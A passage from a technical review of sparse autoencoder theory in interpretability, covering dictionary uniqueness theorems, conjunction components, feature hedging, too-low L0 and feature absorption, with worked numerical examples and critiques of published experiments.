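Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries with the same width and the same k, but nobody knows the right values for a trained network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that a true dictionary with M directions describes every input exactly, using at most K of them with non-negative strengths. They also assume that every dictionary under comparison satisfies the lower half of the RIP at its own sparsity level. Their Theorem 1 then places these limits on any other exact dictionary:

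- It can't describe every input with fewer than K components, whatever its width.
- If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K components on some input.
- If it has M directions and uses at most K at a time, it is the true dictionary up to order.

The theorem doesn't exclude wider dictionaries that use K or more components. It also assumes that, for every set of K variables, the inputs on which only those variables are active don't fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. No finite data set meets this condition when K is 2 or more.

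The first limit follows from the richness assumption. A dictionary that uses k < K components at a time can reach only finitely many k-dimensional subspaces, and by that assumption these can't contain all the inputs for a set of K variables.

The second limit is harder to prove. Peng and colleagues first show that each true direction is a combination of at most k directions from the rival dictionary, and they link it to those directions. If k is less than 2K, any group of up to 2K true directions is linked to at least as many rival directions as it has members. Also, no group of up to K true directions is linked to 2K or more rival directions. Together these facts imply that a group of any size is linked to at least as many rival directions as it has members. By Hall's theorem, each true direction can then be matched with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary has at least M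 directions. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves and used AI to prove the full theorems, with proofs checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

Recovery depends heavily on richness. Suppose each input shows one of three colours and one of three shapes, always at strength 1, and the six directions for colours and shapes are linearly independent. A dictionary with those six directions needs two components to describe each input, while a dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination such as "red triangle", needs only one.

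If the true variables are the six simple ones, the data aren't rich enough for the theorem to apply, because two colours never occur together and the strengths never vary. If they are instead the nine combinations, K is 1 and the data are rich enough. By the theorem, the combinations are then the unique efficient dictionary, and the six simple directions just meet the second limit, with 2K = 2 components. But a network could still compute colour and shape separately. The theorem therefore identifies the most economical description of the data, which matches the variables the network computes only if the data vary freely enough.

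Peng and colleagues also prove a version for dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately, which is closer to what SAEs do. It assumes that exactly K variables are active on every input, that each variable is sometimes active without each of the others, and that strengths spread over their whole range. The learned dictionary must satisfy the lower RIP, and its reconstruction loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its width m. It then approximately recovers every variable whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all variables after the m most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common variable falls as 1/i², the number of variables guaranteed to be recovered grows only like √m, so making the dictionary four times as wide doubles that number. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. Their experiments comparing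 SAEs across widths and data sets on two embedding models are consistent with the theory.

### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Dictionary uniqueness assumes that someone has found an exact sparse description. Other theorists have studied the SAE itself, including its encoder and its loss.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE without biases or an L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. They assume that the latent variables are independent and equally common, and that no two directions have a positive inner product, as in the example with directions 120 degrees apart. They state in their theorems that if variables are so rare that almost no input has two of them, the true directions minimize the reconstruction loss and the SAE recovers every code. They add that this solution is unique if the SAE also has the right width.

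When several variables are active, the encoder makes mistakes even with the right dictionary. In one example, the directions are 120 degrees apart and the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The activations are (0.17, 0.3), and the SAE returns the code (0.3, 0, 0), which misses the second and third variables. No method could have found the third, because the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same activations. But exact sparse coding would have found the second, so the encoder caused that error.

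In another example, the second and third variables have opposite directions, and the true code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0). Cui and colleagues call this shrinking. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the first variable is the strongest. The returned code reproduces the activations perfectly, so the layer itself lacks the missing information.

The uniqueness claim also needs a sparsity condition. Without a sparsity penalty, an SAE with at least 2d components can use the positive and negative halves of each axis as its directions and reconstruct every activation vector exactly, whatever the true directions are. For example, the true directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) meet the assumptions, but rotating all four by 45 degrees gives another dictionary with zero loss. The rotated dictionary uses two components for each pure input where the true one uses one, so a TopK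 constraint with k = 1 or an L1 penalty would rule it out. The same construction shows that the true directions don't generally minimize the loss when several variables are active, although Cui and colleagues state that they do if the directions form opposite pairs or polygons.

The assumption about inner products is also very restrictive, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it. Cui and colleagues tested their theory with 200 variables in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem. When they made the variables rarer, the average number of variables that activated the same component fell, as they had predicted. This agrees with the general idea that sparsity helps.

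Cui and colleagues start their remedy by comparing two losses. Let e be the error in the code. An SAE with the true dictionary A has the loss ‖Ae‖², while a researcher cares about ‖e‖². In the example with the vanished variables, the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.5, because most of the error cancels out in the activations. They therefore weight each coordinate's reconstruction error, giving less weight to coordinates where more variables interfere. The interference is unknown in practice, so they use the variance as a proxy for how cleanly a coordinate represents one variable.

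On synthetic data with many active variables, the weighted loss gave codes closer to the true ones. It was also tested on SAEs trained on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each component was scored by how well a language model could predict its activations from a written summary of its top examples. The weighted loss raised the average score by 3.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points in individual layers. This is decent evidence that the weighted loss makes components easier to describe, but components could be easier to describe without being the true variables.

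Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this kind of analysis to related methods. Their model takes one set of activations as input and predicts another as output. If the two sets are the same, the model is an SAE. If the output comes from the next layer, it is a *transcoder*, and if both sets join the activations of several layers or models, it is a *crosscoder*. As variables become very rare, inputs with one active variable dominate the loss. They prove that the loss is then close to its minimum if and only if the model correctly predicts the output for each variable when only that variable is active.

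Correct prediction is weaker than recovery. For an SAE, the positive and negative axes pass the prediction test while recovering none of the variables. Both analyses also rely on pure inputs, which superposition was supposed to make unnecessary. Assuming that almost every input has at most one active variable is much stronger than assuming separability, because it makes pure inputs common. In the earlier calculation, with 32 variables active on average, the share of pure inputs was 4 × 10⁻¹³.

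Tang and colleagues also ask how training can get stuck. Suppose an SAE has two components, only the stronger of which may be active on any input, and the first is always stronger. The second is then dead, because it never contributes and so gets no gradient and can't improve. If the two variables have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), activate the first component equally and contribute to the loss in a ratio of 3 to 1, the best direction for that component is the weighted average (0.75, 0.25). Tang and colleagues call this absorption. Interpretability researchers usually use the word differently, to mean that a general component fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers.

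Tang and colleagues describe this state as a local minimum, but they optimize only the decoder. If training can also change the encoder, the loss in this example keeps falling until the component represents only the first variable. Either way, one variable has no component of its own while another component is unused. This helps explain why resampling, which restarts dead components with new weights, works. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't show that training converges to the right answer.

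Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove convergence for a different training method. They assume that each activation vector is a non-negative combination of a few directions, drawn from a specific statistical model that allows more directions than dimensions. Each component of their SAE has a bias that determines how easily it activates. The algorithm keeps adjusting these biases, instead of adding a penalty, so that components activate rarely without stopping entirely. Chen and colleagues prove that this recovers all the true directions under the conditions of their model. The proof uses a wide SAE to give training a good starting point, then tracks how the weights converge.

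The theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm. For language models, Chen and colleagues developed a variant called Group Bias Adaptation and tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error among the methods they compared, and it learned more consistent components across runs than TopK did. They also report that it needs no tuning. The consistency is encouraging, but the components can't be checked against the model's true variables, because nobody knows what those are.

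### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if training returned the same dictionary every time, the codes could still differ, because by a theorem of Nelson and colleagues, encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different components. With the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), adding t to the first two activations and subtracting t from the third leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so an encoder that may use three components could shift gradually from one code to another across inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but differ in when the third component is active.

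The RIP would rule this out, but it applies to every combination of directions. For a dictionary of 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time, there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 to check. Ordinary SAEs can also violate it because their codes can't be negative. They often learn two opposite directions to represent one variable that takes both signs, and opposite directions are linearly dependent. Nelson and colleagues therefore let activations have either sign and keep the k largest in absolute value.

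They also relax the RIP. Their approximate version takes two inputs at random, combines the sets of components active on each, and requires the isometry only for those combined sets. A combination that never occurs can't do any harm. The theorem also needs some variety in the data:

1. For each component, there must be pairs of inputs that have only that component in common.
2. For any two components, there must be pairs of inputs with no active components in common, one using the first component and the other using the second.
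3. For each set of components that occurs together, the strengths must fill out some region instead of following a fixed pattern.

Under these conditions, two SAEs with low error on almost every input have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. These conditions require far less coverage than Hillar and Sommer do, since each component only has to appear alongside a variety of others, not in every possible combination.

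The theorem is about agreement between SAEs. If the true variables met the same conditions, the same reasoning would suggest that a low-error SAE must match them too, but we can't tell from the data whether they meet those conditions. The error also has to be small, but the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left about 15 to 18% of the squared length of the activations unexplained.

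The approximate RIP can be measured using the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the matrix of inner products between n active directions, each of length 1. If the directions are perpendicular, all the eigenvalues are 1, so the measure is the average of (λᵢ − 1)². For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it should be about 79/768, or 0.10. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and adding the measure to the training loss reduced this to 0.11.

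However, a low average doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. If the 80 directions were linearly dependent, one eigenvalue would be zero, which adds only 1/80 = 0.0125 to the average. So the score could be 0.11 even if the directions had the dependence that makes codes ambiguous. The smallest eigenvalue would be a better test and is just as easy to compute for the sets that occur.

The table compares the assumptions of all these results. If one variable never occurs without a more general one, the data violate the requirement in almost every row. The row for Chen and colleagues may be an exception, because their requirement depends on the details of their statistical model.

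| Result | Active variables per input | Condition on the directions | What the data must include | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hillar and Sommer | At most k | Spark above 2k | k + 1 inputs for every set of k variables | An exact dictionary of the same width and sparsity is the true one |
| Peng and colleagues, exact fit | At most K | Lower RIP | Every set of K variables, with freely varying strengths | A smaller exact dictionary needs at least 2K components on some input |
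| Peng and colleagues, approximate fit | Exactly K | Lower RIP | Each variable sometimes active without each other one | A dictionary with near-optimal loss recovers the most common variables |
| Cui and colleagues | Almost never more than one | No positive inner products | Independent, equally common variables | The true directions minimize the loss; uniqueness needs a further condition |
| Tang and colleagues | Almost never more than one | Small inner products | Pure inputs for every variable | Near-minimal loss means correct predictions for pure inputs |
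| Chen and colleagues | A few | Set by their statistical model | Samples from that model | Training with adapted biases finds all the directions |
| Nelson and colleagues | At most k | RIP on combinations that occur | Pairs of inputs that share only one component, and pairs that share none | Two SAEs with low error nearly agree on directions and codes |

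## How components merge into conjunctions

When every input shows exactly one colour and one shape, a network could have separate latent variables for colours and shapes, or one for each pair, such as "red triangle". Chris Olah contrasts these two options in an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research website.

An SAE can turn the first representation into the second. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and every active variable has strength 1. The true code for a red triangle then has an L1 norm of 2. A single component for the pair has the direction (red + triangle)/√2 and needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the input exactly, so an L1 penalty favours the pair if the dictionary has room for it. The result is a *conjunction component*, which represents a combination of latent variables. *Attribution-Guided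 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists such components among the typical failures of sparsity penalties and credits the point to Wattenberg and Viégas.

### The Swimmer images with a wider dictionary

Without the torso, the Swimmer images have only one exact non-negative factorization with 16 components, one for each position of each limb. If we treat the 16 limb positions as perpendicular unit vectors, each image's code has an L1 norm of 4, because the image contains four of them. With more components, a factorization can put some of the limbs into groups and give every combination of positions within a group its own component. A group of g limbs then adds √g to the L1 norm, whereas g separate limbs would add g.

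| Components | Width | Active per image | L1 norm per image | Ways to group the limbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four single limbs | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One pair and two single limbs | 24 | 3 | 2 + √2 = 3.41 | 6 |
| Two pairs | 32 | 2 | 2√2 = 2.83 | 3 |
| Three limbs together and one single limb | 68 | 2 | 1 + √3 = 2.73 | 4 |
| Whole images | 256 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row reproduces all 256 images exactly. With 32 components, the left arm can share its components with the right arm, the left leg or the right leg, and the L1 norm is the same in all three cases. So a dictionary that is unique at the true number of components is not unique, and does not have the lowest L1 norm, when more components are allowed.

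A single spare component is enough to produce a conjunction. Adding a 17th component for "left arm up, right arm up" lowers the L1 norm by 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 on the one image in 16 that shows both. A component for any of the 96 such pairs of positions would lower it by the same amount.

A code that gives each whole image its own direction has the lowest L1 norm an exact code can have. If all directions have length 1, the triangle inequality implies that every exact code has an L1 norm of at least the length of the activation vector, which is 2 here. An ordinary SAE encoder can also compute the whole-image code. If u is the direction of one image, its inner product with that image is 2, and with any other image it is at most 1.5. The activation ReLU(4(u·x − 1.5)) is then 2 for the right image and 0 for all the others.

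A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so merging depends on k instead. With k = 4, single limbs and pairs both reconstruct the images perfectly, so they have the same loss. With k = 2, only pairs can reconstruct the images perfectly.

### How a common pair displaces a rare variable

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues that conjunctions can also take up components, leaving too few for other variables. In Till's example, a layer has three latent variables and the SAE has three components. The first two variables are common and often occur together. The SAE could learn all three variables, or it could learn the first alone, the second alone and the two together, and leave out the third.

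The second option lowers the L1 norm when the common variables occur together, but increases the reconstruction error when the rare one occurs. Suppose the directions are perpendicular, all strengths are 1, and λ = 0.1. Allowing for shrinkage, the conjunction lowers the loss by 0.056 on each input with both common variables, while dropping the rare variable raises it by 0.90 on each input with that variable. The second option therefore has the lower average loss if the common pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as the rare variable. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is about 2.4 times. Concepts in text differ in frequency by far more than that, so the argument is plausible for language models.

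Till considers two remedies and doubts both. Lowering λ weakens the pressure to merge, but also the pressure towards sparse codes. Widening the dictionary makes room for the rare variable, but if the two common variables vary in strength, the extra components may instead represent that pair in different proportions, such as a lot of the first variable with a little of the second.

In the replies to the post, Till also doubts that even an infinitely wide SAE could describe every input with a single active component. A one-layer encoder would also activate components for nearby directions, unless all inputs had the same magnitude. The Swimmer images all have the same magnitude, so the threshold of 1.5 works. An image with twice the magnitude that shared three limbs would pass the threshold.

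Bricken and colleagues found separate SAE components for the word "the" in different kinds of mathematical writing, with finer distinctions in wider SAEs. They suggest that the network itself may have variables this narrow. Till suspects that the components are conjunctions of broader variables, such as "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology". Two conjunctions of perpendicular variables that share one part, like "red triangle" and "red square", have a cosine similarity of 0.5. In the replies to Till's post, one reader reports that the directions of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small lie much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions do. That fits Till's explanation, but a network with narrow, overlapping variables would produce the same pattern.

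Till proposes penalizing the cosine similarity between directions. One reader tried this on a one-layer language model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 was almost unchanged at 17 to 18, but the test doesn't show whether the new components were closer to the network's true variables.

More recent work still uses similarity to measure merging. *C2R* (2026) finds each component's highest cosine similarity with any other component, averages these values, and treats a high average as a sign that components overlap instead of being atomic. Its method scores better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and slightly better than OrtSAE, a variant that pushes directions apart. However, this measure can miss conjunctions, even in a very small network.

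### Conjunctions in a two-dimensional network

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, built a network with two pairs of latent variables, labelled here as colours (red and blue) and shapes (circle and triangle). Each input has one colour and one shape, with strengths between 0 and 1, and the four combinations are equally common. A small autoencoder of the kind that Elhage and colleagues studied compressed these inputs to two dimensions. It stored red and blue as opposite directions on one axis, and circle and triangle as opposite directions on the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs with four components on the two-dimensional activations.

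In the first experiment, the colour and the shape always had the same strength. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any true direction. The other four learned the diagonals instead, which stand for combinations such as "red circle", and no learning rate or penalty reliably fixed this.

This experiment is weak evidence that the method fails. With equal strengths, every activation vector lies on one of the diagonals, so nothing in the data shows that a red circle has two parts. Readers objected that the combinations are the true variables of this dataset, and the lead author accepted this in the comments on the post. Anders and colleagues had already called the data contrived.

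In the second experiment, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs found the diagonals even more consistently. The activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the true axes, and the energy criterion of Dorrell and colleagues would recover those axes because no corner is missing. A square has the same variance in every direction. These facts rule out two explanations that some readers proposed, that these activations also contain no trace of the original axes and that the diagonals are the directions of greatest variance.

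The L1 penalty is a better explanation. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, the true code has an L1 norm of a + b, which averages 1. The code along the diagonals has a norm of √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The difference is small, and the diagonal code is no sparser by L0, since it also uses two components on almost every input. The diagonal code is also misleading, because when a red circle is more red than round, it activates "red circle" and "red triangle", although the input contains no triangle.

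In the third experiment, only a colour or only a shape was active on 75% of inputs. More SAEs found the true directions, but many still didn't. The penalty can't fully explain these failures, because with independent strengths and exact reconstruction, the average L1 norm is 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. By the same calculation, the true directions have the lower average norm once about 22% of inputs contain only one variable. Many of these SAEs must have converged to a solution with a higher loss than the true directions, perhaps because training gets stuck easily with a dictionary this small.

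Anders and colleagues also tried Till's remedy, and it didn't help. The four diagonals are perpendicular or opposite to one another, like the four true directions, so a penalty on cosine similarity is the same for both sets. The similarity measure in *C2R* would also give both sets the same score. When Anders and colleagues penalized the absolute value of the similarity, some directions collapsed onto each other and stayed there.

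Anders and colleagues point out that two groups of two variables are a special case. With n variables in each group, there are 2n variables and n² pairs that take one variable from each group, and both numbers are 4 when n = 2. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the separate variables when n is large, because each pair is then rare.

### When separate variables win

In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 forum post, a coauthor gave a larger example with two groups of nine variables and an average of three active in each group. A dictionary of the 18 separate variables uses six components per input on average. According to the comment, a dictionary of all 81 pairs would use nine, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the separate variables.

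The figure of nine assumes that every active variable in one group combines with every active variable in the other. But if all six variables have strength 1, an SAE can reproduce the input with three pairs, with each variable appearing in exactly one pair. This code is sparser by both measures, with three active components instead of six and an L1 norm of 3√2 ≈ 4.24 instead of 6. It isn't unique, because there are six ways to match the variables.

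If the strengths differ, matching takes more components. With strengths 3, 2 and 1 in the first group and 2, 2 and 2 in the second, some variables have to be split between pairs, so matching takes four components, which is still fewer than six.

A code using only pairs can't reconstruct an input whose two groups have different totals, because each pair adds the same amount to both groups. An input with four active variables in one group and two in the other, all at strength 1, has totals of 4 and 2. The example should contain many inputs with unequal totals, since three is only the average number active in each group. Its conclusion can therefore be right, but because the pairs can't reconstruct the data, not because they use more components.

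A dictionary with room for both the 81 pairs and the 18 single variables avoids the problem. It can describe the last input with two pairs and two single variables, which gives an L0 of 4 and an L1 norm of 4.83. With single variables alone, both are 6. If all strengths vary freely, the L0 advantage disappears because of the first limit in the theorem of Peng and colleagues. The L1 advantage remains, because a pair still adds √2 to the norm, while two single variables add 2.

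So freely varying strengths keep the variables separate under a limit on L0, but not under an L1 penalty in a wide dictionary. Under the L1 penalty, the variables stay separate when components are scarce and the variables appear separately on some inputs.

Peng and colleagues illustrate that protection with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a lone tree, this person also needs a word for "no sidewalk". The vocabulary is then as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and a lone tree takes two words instead of one. But if the tree usually has a sidewalk next to it and the sidewalk never appears alone, the vocabulary with "sidewalktree" uses fewer words on average. Correlated variables are therefore at more risk of merging than independent ones.

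### Correlated variables in a narrow dictionary

A dictionary that is too narrow can also mix variables, because of the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) call this *feature hedging*. They trained single-component SAEs on data with two latent variables, which had perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they were active. Variable 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often variable 2 was active with it.

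One component should arguably represent variable 1 alone. But if the component is active exactly when variable 1 is, the error is smallest when the SAE's constant term equals the average activation vector with variable 1 off, and the component's direction equals the difference between that average and the average with variable 1 on. If variable 2 is more common in one case than in the other, the direction also includes part of variable 2.

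| Relation between the variables | Variable 2 active when 1 is on | Variable 2 active when 1 is off | Predicted amount of variable 2 in the component | Result in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None |
| Variable 2 occurs only with 1 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | About a quarter as much as variable 1 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Some, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
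| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative amount |

The simple prediction has the right sign in every case. In the second row, it is slightly too low because the component's activation also rises when variable 2 is present. Accounting for this raises the prediction to 0.24, very close to the result.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only when the variables were positively correlated. In that case, variable 2 can activate the mixed component on its own, which makes the code less sparse. When the correlation is negative, the component contains a negative amount of variable 2, so variable 2 does not activate it. When variable 2 occurs only with variable 1, it never activates the component on its own. In both cases, mixing adds few activations for the penalty to reduce. An SAE with two components recovered both variables perfectly in the two correlated cases. When variable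 2 occurs only with variable 1, the two-component SAE makes other errors, which belong under absorption.

Nobody knows how many variables a language model has, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 components to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old component had contained part of a variable that now has its own component, its direction should move along the new component's. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement expected along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell as width increased. It was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but was still above zero at 65,536.

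In one case study, a new component responded to CSS scripts, which set the appearance of web pages. The old component that lost most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to them. This is a convincing example of what the theory predicts. The overall numbers are harder to interpret because random directions are a lenient baseline. New components point where activations vary a lot, and ordinary drift during training could also move the old directions that way.

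### Too few active components

Even a dictionary of the right width mixes variables if it allows too few of them to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on five latent variables with perpendicular directions. Each variable was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number active per input, was 2. The first variable was correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five. With L0 set to 1.8, an SAE that started with the correct dictionary moved away from it during training. The components for the other four variables each gained some of the first variable if the correlation was positive, and a negative amount of it if the correlation was negative. Without correlation, there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the components hardly resembled the true variables.

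Negative mixing could be very common in language models, since most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a component for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

They use an example with two variables and two components, only one of which may be active on each input, to explain why a different dictionary can have lower error than the true one. Suppose the first variable occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and all strengths are 1. The true dictionary misses one variable whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. The error falls to 0.15 if the first component mixes the two variables' directions in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 and the second component stays the same.

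A full conjunction does even better. If one component is the first variable and the other is both variables together, every input needs only one component and the error is zero. If the second variable also occurs alone, this dictionary misses half of that variable's squared length on those inputs. It still has a lower error than the true dictionary as long as the two variables occur together more than half as often as the second occurs alone. An L0 that is too low can therefore produce a conjunction like "red triangle" even with no L1 penalty and no spare components.

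Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general result for perpendicular directions and an SAE that has no biases and shares weights between encoder and decoder. If the true dictionary sometimes keeps variable i and drops variable j although both are active, it isn't even a local minimum of the error. Tilting component i towards variable j by a small amount ε changes the average error at the rate

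−2 · P(i kept, j dropped) · E[mᵢmⱼ | i kept, j dropped],

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths. The tilt also does harm on inputs where variable j is absent or has its own component, but that harm is proportional to ε², so for a small enough tilt the gain is larger.

The theorem explains only part of the experimental results. Strengths are positive, so the formula always favours a positive tilt, even when the variables are independent or negatively correlated. This contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's statement that correlation determines the sign. The experiments probably differ from the theorem because the trained SAEs have a constant term, which the theorem leaves out. As with hedging, this term can absorb the dropped variable's average contribution, leaving only the correlation to affect the direction.

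A larger experiment had 50 variables in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered every variable. At 18, it learned some wrong mixtures but also many correct components, while at 5 every component was wrong. Yet the SAE trained at 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary restricted to the same L0 (4.88). SAEs are usually compared by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and below the true L0 such a plot would make a perfect SAE look worse than a wrong one.

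Starting training with L0 too low can also do lasting damage. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many of the SAE's components stayed wrong. The SAE still found the correct variables when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11, so it seems safer to start too high. Mixing also occurs when the dictionary is too narrow. With only 25 components for the 50 variables, it was mildest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common variables that are active at once, but it didn't disappear.

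The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions, which should rise when many components contain parts of the same variables. In the 50-variable experiment, this average was lowest at the true L0. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 components on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below roughly 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few components can detect a labelled concept, peaked near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

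The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that those SAEs are too sparse, at least for the layers tested, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right L0. Some of the similarity curves are almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. At an L0 of 750, some components on Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so one setting may not suit every component. The measure would also fail to detect the diagonals that Anders and colleagues describe, because they are no more similar to one another than the true directions are.

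### Merging in theory and in training

Most of these arguments are about which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not reach that dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for conjunctions in L1-penalized SAEs trained on 256 latent variables in 64 dimensions. When the variables were all independent, about eight were active at once. In some settings, up to half of the variables could occur only together with a particular partner. Exact sparse coding of two variables is known to merge them in this case. Plascencia counted a component as a merge if it nearly equalled a combination of two true directions.

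None of the 200 SAEs contained a merge, and none recovered all the variables. The best setting, with 512 components, recovered 3.6% of the variables on average. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimization procedure, also contained no merges, and none recovered all the variables.

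These results are consistent with the smaller experiments, which had far fewer variables and mostly little or no superposition. Plascencia also used the plain L1 design, without the methods researchers now use to revive dead components. Still, the results suggest that clean conjunctions may be less typical of a failed SAE than small examples imply. A component that mixes a dozen variables in unequal amounts would not count as a merge of two and would be much harder to recognize than "red triangle".

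## How components split and absorb one another

Nested variables, such as "labrador" within "dog", have failed to meet almost every uniqueness condition so far. In an SAE, this failure appears as *absorption*, where the general component does not activate on cases that a more specific component covers, or as *splitting*, where several narrower components replace the general one entirely.

### Why a labrador silences the dog component

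Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions d and l of length 1, and each has strength 1 when active. A labrador then produces the activations d + l, and the faithful code has an L1 norm of 2. A merged direction, (d + l)/√2, lowers the norm to √2, as with "red triangle". The labrador component can point in this direction while the dog component stays at zero for labradors.

Absorption can happen even in a dictionary of exactly the right width. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador direction l is never needed on its own, and the merged direction can replace it. "Red triangle" needed a spare component because some triangles aren't red, so the dictionary still had to represent triangles separately.

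Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and proved that the loss falls all the way from the faithful code to the absorbed one. Let δ rise from 0 to 1, give the labrador component the direction l + δd, and let the dog component read the activations along d − δl. On a labrador the dog component's activation is then 1 − δ, and on any other dog it is still 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. Their proof lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving. With directions of length 1, the L1 norm on a labrador is

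(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which still falls steadily from 2 to √2, so training has no barrier to cross.

*C2R* includes a lemma that TopK also favours absorption, because the absorbed code has one active component instead of two. As with conjunctions, this matters only on inputs where k is too small to include all the active variables.

Splitting happens when the dictionary has a component for every breed. Each breed's direction can include d, so the general dog component never activates, and the dictionary needs n components for n breeds instead of n + 1. Bricken and colleagues reported the best-known case. A narrow SAE had one component for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider SAE had three, for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII text. The L1 penalty would produce this split even if the network had a general variable for base64, so the split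 doesn't show that the network lacks one.

### Absorption in small experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with four components on four variables with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the variables were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one variable (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's component was inactive whenever the child was active, and the direction of the child's component included the parent's direction. The two variables that remained independent were unaffected.

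Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent component | Child component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child component supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction regardless of the parent's actual strength, and the parent component adds whatever is missing. In this SAE, a "dog" component would barely respond to labradors.

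Absorption doesn't require strict nesting either. When the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent component still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 variables without an L1 penalty also showed clear absorption.

### The first-letter study

Testing for absorption in a language model requires a general variable whose correct value is known for every input. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave the model a few examples, such as that "tartan" starts with T, and then asked it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, and compared it with the best-matching SAE component. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma-2-2B, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 components.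 They also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. In one SAE on layer 3, component 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its detections are right with how many cases it finds, is 0.81. But it doesn't activate on the word "short". Component 1085 does, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. This similarity is about a fifth of component 6510's, but component 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

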